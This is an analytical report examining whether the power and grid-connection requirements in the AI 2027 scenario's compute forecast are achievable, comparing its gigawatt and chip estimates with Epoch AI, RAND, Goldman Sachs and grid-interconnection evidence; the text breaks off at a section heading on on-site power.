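# Power and data center objections to the AI 2027 compute forecast

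## What the forecast says about chips and power

*AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by a small nonprofit called the AI Futures Project, is a scenario of how artificial intelligence might develop up to the end of 2027. In it, a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that first write code, then do AI research better than any human, and by December 2027 outdo the best humans at every cognitive task. This takes a very large number of chips and the electricity to run them. Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), one of the scenario's supplements, estimates both. It projects that the world's stock of AI computing power will grow tenfold between March 2025 and December 2027, and that running it will take about 60 gigawatts. Critics argue that utilities and builders cannot deliver that much power so soon.

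According to the AI Futures Project's *About Us* page, Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Dean wrote the scenario's content. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote it to make it more readable. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI governance researcher, directs the group. Dean specializes in forecasting how many AI chips the world will make and who will use them. At the time, Dean was finishing a master's degree in computer science at Harvard, with a focus on hardware and machine learning.

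The scenario in *AI 2027* depends heavily on the compute forecast. About half of its AI progress comes from more computing power and the other half from better algorithms. Developing better algorithms also takes chips, because researchers have to run experiments. By September 2027, OpenBrain has 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person, but algorithmic progress speeds up only about 50-fold because there isn't enough compute for all the experiments they could run. Fewer chips would slow AI progress during the period when the scenario has it moving fastest.

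Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that Kokotajlo's median date for the takeoff in AI research had slipped from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal forecast, the single most likely year, and Alexander suggested treating the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile fast one. That caveat is about when the AI breakthroughs arrive. The supplement gives its chip and power numbers as best guesses, with one figure per year, and doesn't mark them as a fast case.

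### The units

AI chips differ a lot in speed, so Dean converts them all into H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the processing performance of a single Nvidia H100, the standard high-end AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Processing performance is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each number the chip works on. For the H100, this is about 15,800. *AI Chip Users Documentation*, from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, measures chips against the H100's 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second. Multiplying 1,979 by eight also gives about 15,800, so counts from the two sources are comparable.

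An H100e is a unit of computing power, and one chip can provide several. Dean expects Nvidia's Rubin, the main chip for 2027, to provide six. If every AI chip were a Rubin, 100 million H100e would be fewer than 17 million chips. The count excludes chips with less than about a quarter of the H100's performance.

Power is measured in gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is a billion watts, about what one large nuclear reactor produces. It measures the rate of use at a given moment, whereas an electricity bill measures energy used over time. The relevant figure for the forecast is facility power, meaning everything the data center draws. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures power this way, counting the ordinary processors, network switches, cooling and power conversion losses as well as the AI chips. By that measure, the AI supercomputer with the highest power demand in March 2025, xAI's Colossus,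 needed about 0.3 GW, as much as 250,000 American households. The forecast's 60 GW would be 200 times as much as Colossus needed.

### From chip factories to 100 million H100e

The forecast multiplies two yearly growth factors, 1.35 for chip efficiency and 1.65 for chip production, to get total compute growth of about 2.25 times a year. At that rate, the 8.5 million H100e of late 2024 grow to about 97 million in three years, which Dean rounds to 100 million.

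"Efficient" here means performance per unit of chip area. The yearly factor of 1.35 is a historical trend from Epoch AI, which Dean checks against Nvidia's product line. Performance should rise sixfold from the H100 to Rubin, but Rubin has about 2.4 times the area, so efficiency rises only by a factor of 2.5. This is about what 1.35 gives when compounded over three years.

For the 1.65 figure, Dean considers which of three manufacturing stages will limit the others. Silicon wafer production won't, at least through 2027. In 2023, AI chips used at most 3 percent of the relevant production lines at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most AI chips. Even if AI chip output doubled every year, it would need no more than about 40 percent of those lines by 2027.

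The bottlenecks are advanced packaging, in which TSMC joins processors and memory with dense connections, and high-bandwidth memory, the fast and expensive stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Both expanded about 2.5-fold from 2023 to 2024. TSMC planned to expand packaging 1.6-fold a year through 2026, and SK Hynix, the leading memory supplier, projected a similar rise in demand. Dean expects suppliers to beat those numbers and double raw capacity every year, but he divides by 1.2 because each generation of chips is harder to make, which gives growth of about 1.65-fold a year. This is close to the rate the suppliers had announced, because his optimism about factory expansion and his pessimism about manufacturing difficulty nearly cancel.

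Year by year, the forecast looks like this:

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per unit of chip area (H100 = 1) | 0.9 | 1.22 | 1.64 | 2.4 |
| Chip area made in the year (in H100-sized chips) | 5.5M | 9M | 16M | 25M |
| Computing power made in the year (H100e) | 5M | 11M | 25M | 60M |
| Stock at the end of the year (H100e) | 8.5M | 18M | 40M | 100M |
| Facility power per H100e | 1.0 kW | 0.75 kW | 0.70 kW | 0.55 kW |
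| Total facility power | 9 GW | 15 GW | 29 GW | 62 GW |

The stock grows by a factor of 2.1 in 2025, 2.2 in 2026 and 2.5 in 2027, so 60 million of the 100 million H100e are added in the last year.

### Where the 62 gigawatts come from

Power use grows more slowly than computing power because newer chips do more work per watt. Nvidia's B200, the main chip of 2025 and 2026, has 2.5 times the performance of the H100 for 1.7 times the power. Dean expects Rubin to have six times the H100's performance for about 3.3 times the power. Total computing power therefore grows almost twelvefold between 2024 and 2027, while power draw grows about sevenfold.

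In the 2027 column, a stock of 100 million H100e at 0.55 kW each should draw 55 GW, but the table lists 62 GW. The most likely explanation is that 0.55 kW describes only the new chips and leaves out the older, less efficient ones still running. The figure matches Rubin exactly, since 3,300 watts divided by six H100e is 550 watts. Adding the years separately also gives the table's total. The 40 million H100e in place at the end of 2026 draw 29 GW, and the 60 million made in 2027 draw 33 GW at 0.55 kW each, for a total of 62 GW.

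The same sum for 2026 gives 32.5 GW, while Dean has 29 GW. But the forecast assumes that chips last roughly four years, so about 3 million H100e also drop out of the stock that year. If those are old chips at 1.3 kW each, Dean's rate for 2023, retiring them removes nearly 4 GW. So the arithmetic behind the 62 GW figure is probably sound, and 55 GW is too low. The supplement's summary rounds the 62 GW to 60.

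The order of the steps matters more for the objections. Dean first works out how many chips the factories can make, then how much power those chips would need. The model has no variable for available power, so a shortage would not change the number of chips in the forecast. It also leaves out the wait for a grid connection, permits, and construction time. A chip counts toward the stock in the year the factory makes it, whether or not there is a finished data center to plug it into.

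At one point in *AI 2027*, in mid-2026, China has more power available than chips to use it. The government has power in place at the Tianwan nuclear plant for what would be the world's largest single cluster, but is at least a year away from having the chips to fill it. For the United States, the scenario's footnotes simply add more than 5 GW of new AI power draw in 2025.

### OpenBrain's share and America's

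Dean expects computing power to concentrate in a few companies. The leading AI company, which Dean models on OpenAI, had about 5 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2024, or some 460,000 H100e. By the end of 2027 it would have 15 to 20 percent, or 15 to 20 million H100e. That is a 40-fold increase in three years, because the world's stock grows tenfold and the company's share grows roughly fourfold. Its power draw would reach about 10 GW. OpenAI's own forecast for 2027 is similar, at "low double-digit" gigawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*.

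According to a footnote in *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has 2.5 million H100e in late 2025, has spent $100 billion and draws 2 GW, with construction under way to at least double that through 2026. (The real OpenAI reported about 1.9 GW for the end of 2025.) OpenBrain's campuses are spread across the country and linked by fiber-optic cable so that they can work almost as one. No single site needs 2 GW of electricity, which makes OpenBrain's task easier than supplying it all in one place. The footnotes need some care, because one for September 2027 credits "the project" with 100 million H100e, which in the compute forecast is the stock of the entire world three months later.

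Dean forecasts that AI will use 50 GW of power in the United States by the end of 2027. Generating capacity is projected to reach 1,350 GW by then, up from 1,280 GW in early 2025, so AI's share would be "around 3.5%" (more precisely, 3.7%). This comparison is the closest the supplement comes to addressing whether enough power will be available.

That percentage can mislead because it is a share of generating capacity, which is what power plants could produce if they all ran at full output, and they never do. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* uses average generation instead. On that basis, 30 GW is about 5 percent of the American total, and 50 GW would be about 8 percent. Epoch AI also expects less demand, 20 to 30 GW in the US by late 2027. Dean projects that total US capacity will rise by 70 GW over the period. If America's share of AI power in 2024 matched its share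 of the chips, AI alone would need more than 40 GW on top of what it used then, well over half of the increase.

The 50 GW figure may itself be too high, because the forecast seems to count all American-owned chips as being in the US. In Dean's breakdown of who owns the chips in 2027, American companies hold 87 percent, and 87 percent of 60 GW is about 52 GW. But Microsoft, Google and Amazon all run data centers abroad, and the US grid doesn't have to power those.

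### How sure Dean is

Dean labels each section of the supplement by confidence. The sections on chip production, chip ownership and use, AI research automation and industry metrics are "uncertain but informed", while the section on how a leading company uses its compute is "exploratory", meaning a best guess. The summary, however, describes only production and distribution as relatively independent of the scenario, and everything after them as "far more conditional" on AI progressing as fast as it does in the scenario.

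The power figures fall on both sides of that line. The 62 GW figure for the world is in the production section. The figures of 10 GW for OpenBrain and 50 GW for America are in the industry metrics section, which has the better label but still depends on the scenario.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, a 2026 project, builds on Dean's numbers but puts global AI capacity at about 30 GW at the start of 2026, twice Dean's figure. It says the original forecast does not assume its authors' other predictions about AI. That is mostly right, but Dean uses an efficiency figure of 2.4 for 2027, rather than the trend's 2.2, because Dean expects AI to help design chips by then. Across 25 million chips' worth of silicon, the difference is 5 million H100e, a twentieth of the final stock.

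The forecast depends even more on money. It projects that annual spending on AI data centers will rise from $270 billion in 2024 to $1 trillion in 2027, while the leading company's revenue will rise from $4 billion to $140 billion because of AI agents that can stand in for remote workers. If the agents don't work well enough to bring in that revenue, suppliers will have little reason to double their packaging and memory lines every year.

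*AI 2027* calls its forecast through 2026 "substantially more grounded" than what follows, because up to then it mostly extends existing trends. More than half of the 62 GW arrives in 2027, after that period.

### RAND's 68 gigawatts

The policy research institute RAND had published a very similar number two months earlier. Its newsletter, *Policy Currents* (2025), reported in February 2025 that AI data centers could need 10 GW of additional capacity in 2025 alone, 68 GW in total by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. Dean's 62 GW for 2027 is about 9 percent lower than RAND's 68 GW, which is almost double what all the world's data centers needed in 2022. RAND's figures come from *AI's Power Requirements Under Exponential Growth*, which *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), published by the United Nations telecommunications agency ITU, credits to Pilz, Mahmood and Heim.

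The agreement on 2027 is weaker evidence than it may seem. Like the AI 2027 forecast, RAND starts from the growth of chip supply and derives the power from it, so if a lack of electricity delays the use of chips, both numbers will be wrong. The two efforts were also not entirely separate, since Dean's acknowledgments thank Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim, who co-wrote the RAND report.

RAND was more explicit about what could go wrong. Its 68 GW figure holds only if chip supply keeps growing exponentially, as TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025* reported. The figure is close to California's entire generating capacity of 86 GW. RAND also warned that permitting problems and power shortages delay projects, which might lead American companies to move their data centers abroad.

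## The objection that the power demand is impossible

Dave Friedman, who covers the business of AI computing in his newsletter *Buy the Rumor; Sell the News*, makes this objection in an essay called *The AGI Bottleneck is Power, Not Alignment*. According to the essay, OpenBrain runs 100 million H100e by 2027, which would draw 70 GW at full load. New York State's demand peaks at about 31 GW, so one company would be using more than twice as much power as the whole state.

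Readers of the essay objected that Friedman had given OpenBrain far too many chips. In the compute forecast, 100 million H100e is the whole world's stock in December 2027, and the leading company has 15 to 20 million. At 0.55 kW each, those chips would draw between 8 and 11 GW, which fits Dean's estimate of about 10 GW. Friedman's figure was about seven times too high for OpenBrain. The mistake is understandable because a footnote in *AI 2027* gives the same number for "the project".

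One reader cited the forecast's power section for an even lower figure, 5.4 GW, but Dean's summary gives 10 GW for the same company and month, and that is the figure to use for December 2027. The reader noticed that 5.4 GW was too little for the chips involved. By the reader's count, OpenBrain has 14 million H100e, or about 2.3 million Rubin chips, which would draw 7.7 GW at 3,300 watts each. The reader guessed that 5.4 GW must be the average and 7.7 GW the peak, but the dates may instead have been mixed up. Dean has the leading company using 9 million H100e in the second quarter of 2027, which would draw exactly 5.4 GW at 0.6 kW each, a rate between Dean's rates for 2026 and 2027. The count of 14 million is also early, because it is 18 percent of 80 million, and Dean gives those two figures for August to December rather than for the end of the year.

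The correction makes OpenBrain's power use look much less absurd, but it doesn't change the world total. Friedman's 70 GW comes from multiplying 100 million by 700 watts, the rated power of a single H100. That leaves out servers, networking and cooling, which makes it too low, but it also assumes that 2027 chips are no more efficient than 2023 chips, which makes it too high. These errors nearly cancel, so as an estimate for the whole world, 70 GW is only 13 percent above Dean's 62 GW.

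Soon after the scenario came out, someone in a public question session mentioned Friedman's essay and asked the AI 2027 team whether their costs included cooling and other infrastructure. The team answered that the forecast accounts for both power and cost, and that power shouldn't become a bottleneck by 2027. The supplement's labels support the first claim. Dean's power figures are for the "datacenter", and the annual spending totals include cooling and electrical equipment, although the cost per H100e excludes them. For the second claim, the team pointed to the section that calculates how much power the chips would use. That section's only argument that utilities can deliver the power is a comparison with total American generating capacity.

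### How much power one chip needs

Dean's figure of 1,000 watts for each H100 in a working data center looks too low. The chip alone can draw 700 watts, which leaves 300 watts for its share of cooling and everything else in the building.

Epoch AI estimates how much power the world's AI chips need by multiplying each chip's thermal design power, roughly the most it draws when fully busy, by 2.5. For an H100 this gives 1,750 watts, or 1.75 times Dean's figure. This method implies that 40 percent of a facility's power reaches the AI chips, compared with 70 percent in Dean's figures. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) also puts the chips' share at less than half, but Epoch AI published that guide too, so it isn't independent confirmation.

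The multiplier may not suit H100 servers exactly, because Epoch AI derived it from a data center using Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 newer Blackwell chips, and then applied it to every chip on the market. But a rough check on a real H100 site gives a figure closer to Epoch AI's than to Dean's. xAI's Colossus needed about 0.3 GW in early 2025, and Dean counts 200,000 H100s there, which works out to about 1,500 watts per chip.

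Dean's number for the B200 is harder to defend. The forecast allows 1,700 watts per chip, everything included. Epoch AI's multiplier comes from Blackwell data centers, and if it is right for them, only 680 of those watts would be for the chip itself. That is less than an H100 draws, even though the B200 has 2.5 times the performance.

If 100 million H100e were all actual H100s, they would need 100 GW by Dean's allowance and 175 GW by Epoch AI's. The actual stock would need less, because most of it at the end of 2027 will be newer, more efficient chips. If Dean is right about how fast efficiency improves and wrong only about the starting point, the whole forecast scales up by a factor of 1.75, and 62 GW becomes about 108 GW.

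### The forecast against the end of 2025

Sales figures give a way to check this. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips that Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei have sold, mostly from financial documents. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, which Epoch AI published in May 2026, converts those sales into H100e and estimates how many were running. Here is how the end of 2025 compares with the forecast:

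| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Stock of computing power | 18M H100e | about 20M H100e sold, perhaps 12–16M running |
| Growth in the stock during 2025 | 2.1-fold | about 3-fold |
| Facility power | 15 GW | about 30 GW for all chips sold |
| Facility power per H100e | 0.83 kW | 1.5 kW |

(The last row is the power divided by the stock.) Dean's forecast of chip sales was slightly too low, but within about 10 percent. The power forecast was too low by a factor of two. Nearly all of that gap comes from the power per H100e rather than the higher sales. Epoch AI's figure for power per H100e is 1.8 times Dean's, about the same gap as for a single H100.

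The 30 GW, though, is what all the chips would draw if every one were installed and running at full power at the same time, not a measurement of electricity use. Real chips often draw less than their rated maximum. Sales for the last quarter of 2025 are also partly extrapolated from earlier growth. The difference between maximum and actual draw matters less than it seems, because Dean's figures are also for peak use, and a utility has to be ready for a data center's peak whatever its average use.

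The delay between a chip's sale and its first use matters more. Epoch AI assumes that chips start running one or two quarters after they are sold, which gives 16 million or 12 million H100e in operation at the end of 2025. At 1.5 kW each, they would need 24 or 18 GW, still more than Dean's 15 GW. The assumed delay is partly based on CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips and reported installation times of about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year. Because the number of running chips is inferred from typical delays, it would not show whether a lack of electricity had kept many chips in warehouses for longer, which is the critics' question.

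Some outside evidence suggests that the full 30 GW was not in use. Goldman Sachs' *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) puts demand from all American data centers, including those not used for AI, at 31 GW in 2025. If all the chips were running at their rated power and four fifths of them were in the United States (roughly the share that American companies owned, going by Dean's figures), they would use 24 GW of that. This would leave 7 GW for every other data center in the country, which seems far too little. If the chips were using 18 to 24 GW worldwide, AI's part of the American total would be 14 to 19 GW, which is easier to believe.

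Dean greatly underestimated the power that the forecast's own chips require, but the record also counts against the critics' instinct that such amounts of power were out of reach. By the end of 2025 the industry had bought chips needing about as much power as Dean expected for the end of 2026, and it probably had most of them running within months. By mid-2026, according to Ostrovsky, AI was using tens of gigawatts worldwide, comparable to New York State's peak. Nobody is near 70 GW yet, so the objection may still be right about 2027.

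### What is left to build by the end of 2027

Going from 20 million H100e to 100 million in two years requires growth of about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI expects two- to threefold growth in 2026, based on spending by the largest cloud companies, so chip supply is on the forecast's schedule or slightly ahead of it. Investment is further ahead. Dean projects that $600 billion will go into AI data centers in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027, while Epoch AI expects spending to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion during 2026.

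The power requirement can then be calculated from sales instead of from Dean's starting point. Dean assumes that performance per watt improves 1.26-fold a year, a trend that also comes from Epoch AI. After two years, 1.5 kW per H100e would fall to about 0.95 kW, and 100 million H100e would need about 95 GW. This estimate and the earlier one of 108 GW suggest that Dean's chips need roughly 100 GW, not 62 GW. Reaching that from the 30 GW of late 2025 means adding about 70 GW in two years.

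For the United States, the same correction raises Dean's 50 GW to 76–88 GW. Even after subtracting what American AI data centers already used in 2024, the added demand would be about as large as the 70 GW by which Dean expects the country's total generating capacity to grow. The true figure would be lower, because the 50 GW probably includes some American-owned chips in other countries, but comparing demand with total capacity is still much less reassuring after the correction.

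Goldman Sachs forecasts that demand from all American data centers will reach 66 GW in 2027. Subtracting the 12 to 17 GW that remained for ordinary data centers in the 2025 figures leaves about 50 GW for AI, which is almost exactly Dean's number. But at 0.95 kW each, 50 GW would run about 53 million H100e, while the AI 2027 compute forecast has American companies owning 87 million. Dean could therefore be right about the power and still be wrong about how much computing it supports. Epoch AI's overview of data centers gives 20 to 30 GW for the United States by late 2027, which would support far fewer chips.

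The extra power would almost certainly not make the chips too expensive to run. An H100e that needs 1.5 kW uses about 13,000 kilowatt-hours in a year of constant operation. At American retail prices of 15 to 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, that costs $2,000 to $2,600, while Dean puts the cost of buying an H100e in 2025 at $25,000, not counting cooling or electrical equipment. Ostrovsky argues more generally that energy is cheap compared with hardware, so companies that can afford the chips can probably afford the power. They could pay several times the going rate for electricity before it became their main expense. If power does keep compute below the forecast, it will be because nobody can deliver enough of it in time, at almost any price.

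### One company's gigawatts

OpenAI is a better test than global sales because it has disclosed the electrical capacity of the data centers it rents. That capacity roughly tripled each year, from 0.2 GW at the end of 2023 to 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025, although OpenAI's chart marked the last figure as an estimate. The figures cover data centers that have power, so they don't include chips waiting in a warehouse.

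OpenBrain runs 2.5 million H100e on about the same power in late 2025, whereas Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million. This looks like another case in which Dean forecast the power accurately but not the number of chips.

It is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because Epoch AI worked out the 1.7 million from the 1.9 GW, using the specifications of Nvidia's chips and servers and a guess about which generations OpenAI had. Anyone who thinks Epoch AI allows too much power per chip will think that 1.7 million is too low. The estimate does have some independent support. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud computing in 2025, and dividing that by plausible rental prices gives a broadly similar number of chips. (Dean had predicted $16 billion for the leading company that year.)

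The 2024 figures allow a cleaner comparison because Dean estimated OpenAI's fleet from its reported costs, without using its power capacity. He put the fleet at 460,000 H100e at the end of that year. Dividing OpenAI's 0.6 GW by that number gives 1.3 kW per H100e, compared with Dean's 2024 rate of 1.0 kW. The gap is smaller than the one between Dean and Epoch AI on the H100, but Dean's figure is again the lower one.

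Outside forecasters cited by Epoch AI expect OpenAI to have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. Dean's figures imply that the leading company would draw just under 4 GW on average between April 2026 and March 2027. This assumes the company has 14 percent of a world stock of 38 million H100e, or about 5.3 million, at 0.70 kW each. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, which is also more than Dean's figure of $40 billion.

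OpenAI plans to have "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027, roughly the 10 GW that Dean gave the fictional OpenBrain. If that means 12 GW, Epoch AI calculates that capacity would have to grow 2.5-fold a year from the end of 2025, which is slower than in the previous two years, when it tripled each year. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's fleet, which is newer than the world's on average, needs about 1.1 kW per H100e. If efficiency improves at the usual rate, 12 GW would run about 17 million H100e by the end of 2027, within Dean's range of 15 to 20 million. This is an internal plan, however, and OpenAI could miss it.

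A single company can also grow in a way that the world as a whole can't, by taking over computing power that someone else has already built and connected. Dean relies on this for the leading company's roughly fourfold gain in its share of the world's AI compute. OpenAI had about 10 to 15 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025, a little ahead of the 9 percent that Dean gives the leading company for the second half of that year. Its main rival, Anthropic, agreed in 2026 to rent all of xAI's original Colossus data center, about 300,000 H100e, and part of its successor, for up to $15 billion a year. The chips at Colossus were already running, so Anthropic could get them without any new power lines.

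The story in *AI 2027* depends much more on how much compute OpenBrain has than on the world total. If power shortages held the world to 60 million running H100e, a company with 30 percent of them would still have 18 million. The objection to 62 GW, or to 100 GW, could therefore be entirely correct, and OpenBrain could still have as many chips as Dean forecast.

Renting existing data centers has limits too. Other customers want the same chips, and rental prices rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026, a rise Epoch AI attributes mainly to OpenAI and Anthropic. Together they had 15 to 20 percent of the world's running AI compute at the end of 2025. If they quadruple their compute every year while the world's stock triples, they will double their share in about two and a half years and hold around 80 percent within five. As they run out of existing data centers to rent, more and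 more of their growth has to come from new ones.

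## The objection that the grid and permits are too slow

Comparing AI's demand with America's total generating capacity doesn't explain how an AI company would get the electricity. One commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter took *AI 2027*'s compute forecast to mean that AI companies would buy up existing and planned capacity. A critic in the same thread, apparently Friedman, replied that buying it is the slow part. Other customers have already reserved or queued for most of the planned capacity, so AI companies would have to outbid them, win permit fights and wait for equipment, none of which Dean models.

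Under Mowshowitz's other post, a reader pointed out that a new grid connection took longer than the time left before the scenario splits into two endings. Advanced AI can't speed up those connections if companies need them to build the AI. Another reader suggested that the scenario's special economic zones, where few regulations apply, would solve the problem. But the zones matter mainly for the robot factories of 2028, which is too late for the chips of 2027.

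The warning goes back at least to Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom one of these readers quoted. In *Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster*, a chapter of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he expected the largest training cluster to need 1 GW in 2026 and 10 GW in 2028. He called power "probably the single biggest constraint" on supply, because the grid had little spare capacity and long-term contracts tied up much of the other power. His warning was about single clusters, and OpenBrain avoids part of the problem by spreading its campuses across the country.

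Aschenbrenner also thought natural gas could supply the power. A 10 GW cluster would use only a few percent of American gas production. Even 100 GW would take about 1,200 new wells, which 40 drilling rigs could finish in under a year. Generators and turbines would be harder, but he estimated that they would cost about $100 billion for 100 GW. He also expected an efficient gas plant to take about two years to build, which now looks far too optimistic.

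### From application to electricity

A company that wants 500 megawatts (MW) for a new campus starts by applying to the local utility. Engineers at the utility and the regional grid operator study whether the lines, substations and power plants could serve the campus when demand is highest. Utilities increasingly want a deposit, a letter of credit or a promise to pay for the power even if the company doesn't use it. The utility then orders transformers and high-voltage breakers, strengthens the network where necessary and connects the site, often in stages. The industry calls this whole process interconnection.

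In *US Grid Constraints*, Eliahou Ontiveros, Orejas and colleagues (2026) describe a common pattern in which a utility promises 500 MW for 2027, then moves the date to 2029 because it can't get the equipment sooner. In many cases the utility pays no penalty for being late. They work at SemiAnalysis, a research firm that sells forecasts to the chip and energy industries.

If the region is short of generation, the data center also has to wait for new power plants, which have their own queue. In PJM, the largest US grid, covering much of the mid-Atlantic and Midwest, about 57 GW of proposed plants have cleared their studies and received connection agreements or offers, but many will never run. Since 2020, projects totaling about 24 GW have collapsed after signing agreements, largely because of permit denials, supply delays or failed financing.

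A developer who gets through all that still waits three to four years for a gas turbine, and just as long for the transformer that connects the generator to the grid. Both used to take about 18 months. A gas plant that once took two years now takes at least four, so one that opens in December 2027 had to be under way by the end of 2023.

BNEF, Bloomberg's energy research arm, estimates that an American data center typically takes about seven years to go from first steps to full operation, including 4.8 years before construction starts. On that schedule, a site that is fully operating at the end of 2027 would have been started around 2020, before ChatGPT existed. But some companies have been much faster. According to Ostrovsky, xAI brought a 140 MW data center online in 122 days by installing its own gas turbines.

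### Federal rules and local bans

The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees regional power markets, ordered grid operators in June 2026 to fix their rules for connecting data centers. *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026) reported that the orders stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted but left the operators on a "short leash". Commissioner David LaCerte said FERC would dictate the solutions if the operators failed to act (Howland, 2026, *6 takeaways from FERC's data center interconnection decision*).

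Five operators had filed their plans by mid-November (Patel 2026, *Five Grid Operators Respond to FERC With Distinct Plans for Large-Load Integration*). PJM proposed studying large new users and new power plants together in a single one-year review (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approved that immediately and the first review started in January 2027, it would end around the start of 2028, and the projects in it would still need their equipment. PJM also has a new fast track that studies power plants in about ten months, but this helps little if a plant has to wait three years for its turbine.

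Texas has been friendlier to developers. Its utility commission dropped a proposed non-refundable connection fee in September 2026 and gave projects longer to start drawing power (DiGangi, 2026, *Texas PUC adopts softened rules on data center interconnection*). The changes make applying cheaper but may also leave more speculative projects in the queue.

Elsewhere, opposition has led to moratoriums on new data centers, and lawsuits are challenging those moratoriums as unconstitutional. A ban on new approvals would probably slow growth after 2027 more than it would undermine the AI 2027 forecast, because most large sites due to open by then should already have their approvals.

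### Firm capacity and headroom

Grid planners count a power plant's firm capacity, the output they can rely on when demand is highest, rather than its full rated output. A solar farm rated at 100 MW may add very little firm capacity, because the hours when supply is tightest now tend to come around sunset. Each new solar farm also adds less than the one before, since they all produce at the same time. Four-hour batteries also add less as more are built, because once there are enough to cover the four-hour shortages, the remaining risk comes from longer ones.

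Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues expect the United States to add more than 20 GW of solar and more than 20 GW of batteries a year, measured by rated output, but less than 10 GW of gas in both 2026 and 2027. After discounting each type, they estimate that net firm capacity will grow by only about 15 GW a year. They expect the grid's headroom, which is total firm capacity minus peak demand and the required reserve, to turn negative by 2027. In September, their company predicted that headroom would run out in 2028, so the date is uncertain by at least a year.

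PJM offers the clearest evidence that the shortage is real. It holds auctions in which power plants commit to being available in a future year. The auction for 2027/28 bought about 134.5 GW of firm capacity, 6.5 GW less than PJM needed. That left a reserve of 14.4 percent, against a target of about 20 percent. The target is meant to limit shortages that cut off customers to about one every ten years. The 6.5 GW shortfall, a little under 5 percent of the requirement, makes blackouts more likely, but not certain, during a heat wave or cold snap.

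The PJM shortfall also depends on a demand forecast that includes unfinished data centers. If some of them are finished late, the actual shortfall will be smaller. Even so, PJM has no firm capacity to spare for data centers beyond those it already expects.

### Finding 26 gigawatts in a year

Dean forecasts that the United States will have 50 of the world's 60 GW of AI power at the end of 2027, or five sixths. The same share of the 29 GW forecast worldwide for the end of 2026 is about 24 GW, so American AI data centers would need another 26 GW during 2027.

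With only 15 GW of new firm capacity that year, AI would be 11 GW short even if it got all of it. Factories, chip plants and ordinary data centers need some too, and if AI got two thirds, it would be 16 GW short. The required reserve makes the gap larger still, since 15 GW of firm capacity supports less than 15 GW of new demand.

The 26 GW figure may be too high, however, because some of the American-owned chips behind it are probably abroad. If only half of the world's AI power were in the United States, the increase would be about 16 GW, which would still use all of the new firm capacity. Data centers also don't always run at full capacity. According to the American Public Power Association, Goldman Sachs assumes that they use 70 percent of their capacity, so 26 GW of facilities would draw about 18 GW. But a cautious utility wouldn't plan on the lower number without some guarantee. Epoch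 AI's higher estimate of power per chip would make the gap much bigger.

Goldman Sachs forecasts an increase close to the one in this example, with demand from all American data centers rising by 25 GW, from 41 GW in 2026 to 66 GW in 2027. Its analysts expect the strain on the grid to vary by region, with elevated risks to reliability in the mid-Atlantic, the middle of the country and the Northwest, but relatively little effect in Texas and Georgia, where companies plan to add generation. So a national shortage of firm capacity doesn't stop growth everywhere.

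### Paying for speed

A reader of Mowshowitz's newsletter thought outbidding other industries would be "extremely easy" for companies with so much money. The reader suggested that AI companies could buy out other customers' contracts, or even buy heavy users of electricity and shut them down. The critic replied that paying high spot prices for electricity doesn't get transformers built.

Buying out a factory frees up electricity at a site that already has a grid connection, but the number of factories worth buying is limited. Aschenbrenner wondered when technology companies would start buying aluminum smelters for their gigawatt-sized power contracts. Closing an 11 GW gap would take eleven such smelters.

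Still, there is a strong case for paying whatever power costs. In a December 2025 Epoch AI newsletter, *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, Anson Ho and colleagues write that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Electricity costs little compared with the chips, and so does an on-site power plant. Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), in *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters?*, put the plant's cost at about $5 billion per gigawatt of computing equipment. That is less than a tenth of the value of OpenAI's contracts with Oracle for two sites with their own plants, which are worth more than $150 billion for 2.7 GW of computing equipment, or over $55 billion per gigawatt.

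Holbrook and colleagues calculate that an AI company could earn back the $5 billion in 20 days, assuming annual revenue of $100 billion per gigawatt. That assumption is very generous (three months earlier, their firm had written of "tens of billions"). At $20 billion per gigawatt, paying for the plant would take three months of revenue, which is still a good deal if the plant saves two years of waiting. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Compute Coalition* reaches a similar conclusion from a cost model of data centers, in which the time it takes to get power matters most.

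Buyers can also pay to move up the queue. In one resale of a turbine delivery slot, the buyer paid 16 percent above the original price, or 46 percent with all costs included. A resale only changes who gets the turbine, but higher prices also bring in new manufacturers. Twenty-two manufacturers have now won large orders for off-grid data center power, up from 12 a year earlier. But new factories take time to build. INNIO, which makes gas engines, plans to raise its capacity from 3.5 GW a year in 2025 to about 10 GW, but not until 2030.

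### Power made on site

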